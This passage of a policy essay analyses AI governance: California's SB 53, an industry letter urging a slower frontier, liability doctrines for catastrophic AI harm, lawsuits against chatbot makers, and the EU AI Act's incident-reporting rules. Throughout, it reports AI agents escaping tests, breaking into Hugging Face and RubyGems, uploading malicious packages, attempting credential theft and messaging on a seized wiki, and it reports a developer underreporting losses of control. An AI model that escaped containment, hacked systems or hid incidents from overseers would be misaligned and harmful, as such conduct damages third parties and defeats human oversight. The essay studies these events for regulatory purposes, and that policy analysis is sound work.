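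A better explanation is that Newsom wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do, and SB 53 is mainly a law for collecting that evidence. In September 2026, after the breaches had provided some, he asked officials how to require a shutdown capability and outside evaluators, two requirements he had vetoed. CalMatters describes him as a likely presidential contender in 2028, so public alarm may have influenced him as much as the evidence did.

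The shutdown requirement had dropped out before anyone negotiated the final text of SB 53. Scott Singer, a lead writer of the governor's expert report, told TIME that the report "steers clear" of SB 1047's more divisive provisions, including the kill switch. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and prominent opponent of that bill, was one of the three people who led the work. Leaving out divisive provisions is a sensible way to write a report that many people can accept, but it means that a catastrophe-specific provision can disappear without anyone having shown that it is too expensive, too vague or useless.

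### New supporters in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could realistically slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of such research. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement had 1,324 signatories within days, according to Willison.

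About 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind, according to rough figures in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

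The letter's signatories requested the option to slow down, and they could sign without believing that the time had come to use it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction, complained that the letter was too soft, since "emerging risks" could mean either agents escaping from tests or machines replacing humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was right because it attracted more signatures. The letter is another incompletely theorized agreement, and it leaves open what the signatories would do if the government built the tools and asked when to use them.

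*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that companies should slow down now. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors, which he said must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, outsiders to confirm that they had, and governments to help companies and eventually countries coordinate, but he did not propose to stop training.

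Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development should slow, but the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman also thought companies could start without waiting for an antitrust exemption. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a possible sale of shares. Sceptics have a point about incentives. Amodei writes that coordination would let companies do safety work without losing commercial advantage, and a company near the front has more to gain from that than one trying to catch up. But the same incentive might make the proposal work, because leading companies are more likely to accept a restraint that also binds their rivals.

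Some of the politicians behind the consensus laws have moved in the same direction. On 3 September the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were probably "the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe, though the three laws they had just passed contain no such mechanism. They asked companies to agree on a framework that outsiders could verify, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

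Catastrophic-risk advocates disagree about what to ask for. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, had dismissed Amodei's proposals in June because they did not restrict the development of powerful AI. An agreement to build such AI carefully might satisfy Amodei and most of the letter's signatories but not Amadori.

### Resistance in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and the calls to slow down a "conspiracy". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

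This hurts some catastrophe-specific provisions more than others. California can require a shutdown capability without Trump's help, although Congress could override the state. An international slowdown needs both the US and Chinese governments, and companies that coordinate without federal support may break antitrust law. The export controls on Anthropic's models show that the administration is willing to restrict AI companies for its own reasons. So far those have concerned what a particular model can do, whereas the letter's signatories were worried about the pace of AI development.

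### Whether the support will last

Some organised support existed before the breaches. In 2025, more than 50,000 people from both American parties signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter. The groups that sponsored SB 1047 also stayed together long enough to help pass SB 53.

The companies' support is newer and easier to withdraw. Signing a letter doesn't make an employee part of an organisation with staff, a budget and a lobbyist. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for two legislative proposals, which covered model testing and job losses but not a cap on automated research. Competition could also lead a company to withdraw its support. Anthropic had already decided in February that it would no longer pause alone if it lacked a significant lead.

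The news clearly affected the timing, but events inside the companies seem to have worried employees at least as much. The letter mainly concerned automated research, and Anthropic had published its own work on the subject in June, before the Hugging Face breach.

Public concern about AI is broad. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans called protecting workers and keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important goals for the government. In the same AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with half of Republicans.

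People can tell a pollster that human control is very important without giving anything up. In another poll, about particular dangers, 33 per cent of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction, compared with 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs and 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of extinction (24 against 40 per cent), but majorities in both parties saw a high risk of hacking. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's position than to ControlAI's.

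A proposed California ballot initiative tried to address these worries together. It would create a seven-member commission to certify frontier companies every year, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026). Each company would need a plan for lost jobs, safety risks and loss of human control. The commission could delay an increase in a model's capabilities in limited circumstances, and it could issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. Fines could reach 20 per cent of a company's revenue from California, and some deliberate violations would be felonies. The analyst's review dates from January, months before the Hugging Face breach. Such reviews are routine for proposed initiatives, so this one doesn't show that the proposal had wide support.

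The proposal shows that a drafter can change the result of the removal test. If nobody believed in catastrophe, a union might still fight for a commission that could delay a new model to protect jobs, so catastrophic risk would no longer be the only justification for the power to delay. But companies would also have more reason to oppose the commission. Altman and Amodei have said they would accept a slower pace for the sake of safety, but that doesn't commit them to slowing down because their models are good enough to replace people.

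## Liability for AI harms

The California ballot initiative put lost jobs and loss of control under one commission to attract people worried about either. Liability law can unite such groups with less drafting, because an injured person can sue whatever kind of harm the AI system did. Parents want to sue over chatbots that encouraged their children to kill themselves, consumer groups want compensation for people whom AI products hurt, and catastrophic-risk advocates want developers to pay for the dangers they create. Most companies oppose new liability because a jury's award can be far larger and much harder to predict than a fixed penalty, so liability is a bridge measure rather than a consensus measure.

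Liability has mostly dropped out of the consensus laws. California traded away liability provisions when it passed SB 53, according to Winshell. In November 2026 the governor's panel recommended a shutdown power and limits on automated AI research. But none of the recommendations CalMatters listed concerned liability, although the state's attorney general sued OpenAI the same week.

### One accident under three doctrines

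Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to find cheap medical supplies. The agent breaks into a hospital's network to see what other suppliers charge, and crashes the system that records patients' medicines. A patient gets the wrong dose and is permanently injured. The total harm is $10 million, and the patient and the hospital want the agent's developer to pay.

Under negligence, victims must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. A monitor that would have cut the chance of a $10 million accident by 2 percentage points would have prevented $200,000 in expected harm. Leaving it out was careless if it would have cost $100,000, but reasonable if it would have cost $1 million, in which case the victims must bear their own losses.

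Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when done carefully. A shopping agent that thousands of businesses use doesn't fit that category well. Testing an experimental model's hacking abilities fits better, but a plaintiff would still have to persuade a court.

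Product liability concerns the product rather than the developer's conduct. Victims must show that a defect in the agent's design, manufacture or warnings caused the harm. They can sue even if they never bought the agent. Many American courts call a design defective only if a safer one was available at reasonable cost, which brings the test close to negligence. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product.

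| Doctrine | If the developer was careful | If the model was never released |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Victims lose | Still applies |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Victims can win | Still applies |
| Product liability | Victims can win if the product was defective anyway | Probably doesn't apply |

The last column matters because an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Lawyers usually plead several doctrines at once and see which survive. For example, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence.

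### When the harm is bigger than the company

All three doctrines are weak against catastrophic harm because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a firm worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of harm, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses. Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay all the damages it owes.

A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent it. Suppose an accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and would cause $10 trillion of harm, but the firm can pay at most $1 trillion. Society's expected loss is $10 billion a year, while the firm's expected bill is $1 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $3 billion a year would save society $7 billion a year overall, but the firm would lose $2 billion a year by buying it. Any harm beyond $1 trillion adds nothing to the firm's bill.

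Even a tenth is optimistic. An AI company's value is largely its expected future profits, which would probably vanish after such an accident, and the law generally protects shareholders' other assets. If the catastrophe were bad enough, there might also be no working court to sue in.

Liability can still reduce catastrophic risk when the same precaution prevents both small and large accidents. If the $3 billion safeguard also prevented ordinary accidents that would have cost the firm $2.5 billion a year, it would save the firm $3.5 billion a year in all, $500 million more than it costs. Better isolation of test environments might well be such a precaution. But a method for detecting a model that behaves well until it can seize control of a power grid prevents few small accidents, so the threat of lawsuits over small accidents gives a company little reason to pay for it.

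### Three repairs

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way to close the gap. He would let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. Such cases are near misses in a narrower sense than the term has in incident reporting, because someone must have been harmed enough to sue.

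In the example above, the firm avoids an expected $9 billion a year in liability. Suppose the same danger also produces an average of one such near miss a year. Punitive damages of $9 billion for each near miss would raise the firm's expected annual liability to the full $10 billion, so the firm would buy the safeguard.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how close a particular accident came to catastrophe, so a jury could be guessing at an award of billions of dollars. The reply is that ignoring the catastrophic part of the risk amounts to estimating it at zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. A legislature could spare juries the calculation by setting a scale of charges, though courts could still strike down an excessive charge. Weil's proposal would also require changing the usual rule that punitive damages are for malicious or reckless conduct. In addition, the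 US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and $9 billion would be 900 times the hospital accident's $10 million.

Compulsory insurance would require developers to buy cover before they train or release a dangerous model. Insurers would have to pay for accidents, so they would have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But insurers cannot cover $10 trillion either. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2025, and they have little experience of AI accidents on which to base premiums. Supporters can reply that cover for smaller accidents would still be useful, because the precautions insurers check for may also prevent larger accidents. Mengesha suggests a variation in which companies file emergency plans, declare what would trigger them, and forfeit a bond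 or insurance if a trigger occurs and they fail to act.

Shared industry liability would make other developers pay when the company at fault cannot. American nuclear power has a partly similar system. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant carries its own insurance, and if an accident's damages exceed that coverage, every reactor's operator must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Ten AI companies worth $1 trillion each could in principle cover a $10 trillion accident.

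A careful company will object that it should not pay for a reckless rival. Sharing liability might also make companies more reckless, since each would bear only part of the cost of its own mistakes. The usual answer is to collect all that the company at fault can pay, then charge the others only for the shortfall. Companies would then have a strong reason to watch one another, as nuclear operators began to do through a joint inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. AI companies would find such monitoring harder because they guard their research from competitors. The Price-Anderson Act also limits what the nuclear industry owes, and AI companies would surely ask for a limit too.

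### What legislators tried

SB 1047 came closest to a liability law for catastrophe. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and let the attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages. It would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, and directed courts to look past corporate structures set up to limit liability. Otherwise, a company could limit what it has to pay by putting a dangerous model in a subsidiary with little money. SB 53 has none of these provisions.

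The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made the proof easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

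The EU kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person must prove a defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but not that the producer was careless. A court can presume some of this if the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove it. Member states can no longer cap a producer's total liability for a defect.

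The directive suits a family whose child was harmed by a chatbot, because it covers medically recognised psychological injury as well as physical injury. It would do little about an event like the Hugging Face breach, because only individuals can claim, damage to property used solely for business is excluded, and a producer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market.

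In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and allow individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government to sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. The bill would settle the argument over whether software is a product, but it wouldn't increase the amount a company can pay.

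### Protection in exchange for certificates and reports

Other bills would have reduced liability for companies that accepted some oversight. Early drafts of California's SB 813 offered developers protection against claims for personal injury and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their models. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, had proposed a similar exchange. The enacted law lets a court consider an audit but doesn't require the court to excuse the company.

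The argument for this exchange is reasonable. Juries know little about AI, trials come years after the decisions at issue, and a developer that can earn protection has a reason to let outsiders examine its systems. But developers would look for the certifier with the easiest standards, and certifiers would have a reason to lower their standards to win business. The protection would also matter most after a disaster that the certifier had failed to foresee, and that failure would be a reason to doubt the certificate.

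Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would have made liability protection depend on disclosure instead of certification. If developers published technical information about a model, the bill would have protected them from many suits over mistakes by professionals, such as doctors, who used their AI tools. This narrow protection is easier to defend because a doctor can check an answer before acting on it.

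An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went much further. It would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Under the bill, the firm in the earlier example could have caused $10 trillion of harm through mere carelessness and paid nothing, so its expected liability would have fallen from $1 billion to zero. In return, the public would have received reports much like the ones SB 53 already requires. Catastrophic-risk advocates should be especially wary of this trade, because it gives up liability for the largest harms for a measure that most of industry will accept anyway.

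### The chatbot cases

While legislators argued, people who had been harmed went to court. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that existing consumer, antitrust and criminal laws applied to AI, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

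The most useful early ruling came in a Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product-liability claims proceed, treating the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

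State governments are also suing AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, the Associated Press reported. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued Elon Musk's companies over Grok, a chatbot used to make sexual images of real people without their consent, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The company blamed users who broke its rules and said it had tightened Grok's protections. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and those of Oregon and Virginia are Democrats, so these cases have wider political support than most AI bills.

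Some of the cases concern people who never used the chatbot. A woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her stalker's delusions and that the company knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. British Columbia sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI had failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Survivors and victims' families have also sued over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In November OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss their amended claims, arguing that established law does not recognise them, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026). That argument would matter after a catastrophe, because most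 of the victims would also have no relationship with the company.

### The suits over escaped agents

The Hugging Face breach made liability much more relevant to loss of control. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve evidence and said the company might have broken state and federal law (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026).

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued first, on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. It asks the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but does not seek damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face is not a party, so the group must first persuade the court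 that it has standing to sue. It argues that it does because it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack.

The complaint also cites AB 316, a California law that bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Without that rule, a developer could use a loss of control as an excuse, and this defence would be strongest for the least controllable systems. AB 316 doesn't by itself make the developer liable, because the person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

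California's own suit, which Bonta filed on 16 November, makes two claims. The state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. It also argues under public nuisance law that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. Public nuisance law covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The California Department of Justice calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

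OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but admitted more than 80 to the state, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The complaint also describes an agent that escaped during training on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. The state accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reported.

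No court had ruled on the state's claims in the days after the filing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every affected user.

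The injunction is more important than the money. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests properly before anything worse happens, and that order would be useful even if the company could not pay for a catastrophe. But the nuisance claim is uncertain. California courts accepted a nuisance theory against companies that had promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. A judge would also need technical help to tell whether OpenAI was obeying the order.

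### Which precedents would carry over

Many of the questions in the chatbot cases would be irrelevant to a catastrophe. A ruling on whether a chatbot should discourage a teenager from depending on it, or whether parents received adequate warnings, would not help the victims of an agent that shut down a power grid. A ruling on whether a chatbot's words are protected speech would not help them either, because breaking into a network isn't speech. Even a ruling that AI is a product would not cover a model that escaped before its release.

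The stalking and shooting cases directly raise the question of whether a developer owes a duty to people other than its users, which would also arise in lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A ruling that OpenAI owed no duty to a user's victims could set back catastrophic-risk advocates, because a developer whose model later helped a terrorist could cite that ruling in its defense.

Another question is what a developer should have foreseen. If California proves that OpenAI's own warnings made the breach foreseeable, later victims could use a company's published risk assessments in the same way. That would strengthen liability, but it would also give companies a reason to write vaguer assessments, when published safety reports are already too vague.

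Courts will also have to decide how much weight to give other companies' practices. Virginia uses industry practice against Grok's developer, arguing that most major developers had safeguards against sexual images and that this one chose not to have them. OpenAI uses it as a partial excuse, telling California that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. American law gives that excuse limited weight. In a well-known 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them then. A similar ruling on AI would be valuable because every leading developer may be neglecting the same danger.

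Lawsuits over present harms will therefore probably establish some of the legal doctrine that a catastrophic case would need, mainly in cases where an AI system acted on its own and harmed third parties. Catastrophic-risk advocates with money for litigation would do better to support those cases than cases about how a chatbot talks to its users. But a company cannot pay damages of ten times its worth, whatever the precedent. For the largest harms, liability has to apply before an accident, through injunctions, insurance or damages for near misses. Only injunctions are available without new legislation or a substantial change in the law.

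## Systemic-risk rules inside the rights-focused EU AI Act

The European Union already requires companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models to look for large-scale risks and reduce them, even if their models haven't hurt anyone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine companies that don't. These rules are a late addition to the AI Act, which the Commission designed to keep products safe and protect people's rights. Supporters of the rules therefore didn't have to pass a separate law about catastrophe, but they had to work with product-law concepts that fit AI models poorly.

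### A law sorted by use

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It built on the EU's product-safety laws, under which a manufacturer must make sure a toy or lift is safe before selling it. The Act is stricter about riskier uses. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*, spam filters are almost unregulated, chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and systems for sensitive areas such as hiring count as "high-risk". Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act bans some uses, including social scoring.

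This design works for a program that ranks job applicants, but not for a language model, which can both rank applicants and write malware. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the developers of such models. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties, proposing that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. In December negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk".

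### Articles 51 to 55

Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the model's parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just pass the EU threshold.

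Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as systemic even if it was trained with less compute. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 54 makes companies from outside the EU appoint a representative inside it.

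Article 55 contains the duties that matter most for catastrophe, and only providers of systemic-risk models have them. They must:

- evaluate the model, partly by attacking it in search of weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

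Three of the five consensus measures are in a single article. Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to cover the concerns of several constituencies. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the definition covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A rights advocate could reasonably expect this to include large-scale discrimination. By the removal test, Article 55 is not catastrophe-specific, because privacy and equality groups would have had reasons to defend it even if nobody feared rogue AI.

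### What the Code put first

Article 55 is too brief for a company to work out from it how to comply, so the Act lets providers demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

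Under the safety chapter, a company identifies a model's systemic risks, estimates how serious they are, compares them with limits it sets itself, and decides whether to go ahead. It describes its general method in a framework and the results for each model in a report, and sends both to the AI Office. The company must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but decides for itself whether they are systemic.

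Rights groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe objected to this ranking. The first draft, in November 2024, had included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the third draft moved it to an optional list. The groups argued that the Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, so a code should not treat them as optional. The final text partly met this objection by requiring companies to consider such risks. Catastrophic-risk advocates also lost the separate listing of AI research automation as a risk, which the first draft had included.

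The best defence of the ranking is that discrimination usually depends on how people use a model, and the high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring. Dividing the work this way was reasonable in 2025, but in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, so until December 2027 neither part of the Act will require a detailed check for bias in most hiring software. Older EU laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

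OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Commission has said that companies outside the Code will face closer checks, according to UGGC Avocats' *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication*. Meta still has to obey Article 55, but it can try to show compliance another way.

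The Commission has since begun to make the Code's vaguer parts more specific. Some developers' safety policies judge a model by how much danger it adds to what rivals have already released. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that they could rely on such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. This could make it harder to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a competitor's carelessness, as Anthropic's policy once allowed. In October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a checklist for deciding who inside a company oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks the others' work. It drew on practice in other safety-critical industries.

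### A definition made for products

Incident reporting shows most clearly how the model rules fail to fit the rest of the Act. Article 55 requires companies to report a "serious incident" but relies on a definition in Article 3, which refers to AI systems, the finished products that the original proposal regulated. Latham & Watkins describe it as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly causes a serious outcome. There are four such outcomes:

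1. a death or serious harm to someone's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a software company's servers and copies some passwords before an engineer stops it. Nobody is hurt, the servers aren't critical infrastructure, and the company soon repairs them. The stolen passwords might count as serious harm to property, but only on a broad reading of that term. So the developer might not have to report this loss of control, even though it must assess the risk of one before selling its model.

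The escape could be reportable under the rights provision if the agent had copied customers' personal data, because that might have breached data-protection law, which exists partly to protect a fundamental right. A clause written for rights advocates might therefore lead to a warning that catastrophic-risk advocates need, but only when the agent happens to find personal data.

California's SB 53 has a similar gap, but for a different reason. It defines incidents specifically for frontier models and still requires injury in most cases, while the EU took its definition from a law in which an incident normally means that a product has hurt someone.

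The Code partly fixes this by setting a deadline for signatories to report cybersecurity breaches. They have five days to report a breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that a voluntary code can't add a fifth outcome to the Act.

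The Commission has given less help with the Act itself. Its draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September 2025, covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes Article 55 (European Commission, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*, 2025). That November the Commission released a reporting form for systemic-risk models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies use the form to report the incident's dates, the "resulting harm" and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence and their response. These fields are sensible, but they don't help a company decide whether a harmless escape is serious enough to report.

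The draft guidance also assumed that one system causes one incident. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticized this assumption in January, citing pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without any explicit agreement. Six months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face.

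### Tests before a model is on the market

There is also a dispute over whether the Act applies to tests. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so some experts think the Act did not apply. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

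The official's reading fits the Act's purpose better. Article 55 requires companies to mitigate risks from a model's development, which would achieve little if a company could ignore everything that happened before release. An experiment that breaks into a real company's servers is also hard to call an ordinary laboratory test. But the text exempts pre-market testing, and a company facing a large fine would surely ask the EU's courts to enforce that exemption. The exemption is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, because the company released it that month.

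Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did report it. At the end of July, Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before they became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

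### The RubyGems incident

OpenAI treated the RubyGems attack differently. Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey report in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* that on 11 May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded the software registry with malicious packages, tried to steal users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw, and ran their own code on a related site's servers. *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, in The Brussels Times, reports that RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 files. It isn't clear whether the agents obtained any credentials.

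Independent researchers traced the attack to OpenAI in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but said they were doing harmless tasks and collecting public information. That was partly true, since many of the packages gathered public data from British government websites. But OpenAI's account doesn't explain the attempts to steal credentials, which the company said it could not confirm.

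A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The table compares that incident with the Hugging Face breach and another incident from the spring, in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki.

| Incident | Best argument for reporting it | Formal report to the AI Office |
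|---|---|---|
| German wiki: agents exchanged messages there for two months | Weak, since nobody has shown measurable harm | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems: agents uploaded malicious packages | The Code's rule on cybersecurity breaches | None by 18 September |
| Hugging Face: agents broke into part of its infrastructure | The Code's rule on cybersecurity breaches | Yes |

The Next Web cites a Reuters report that the Commission had received a filing about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. The Act requires companies to report without undue delay, but the Commission would not say when the filing arrived.

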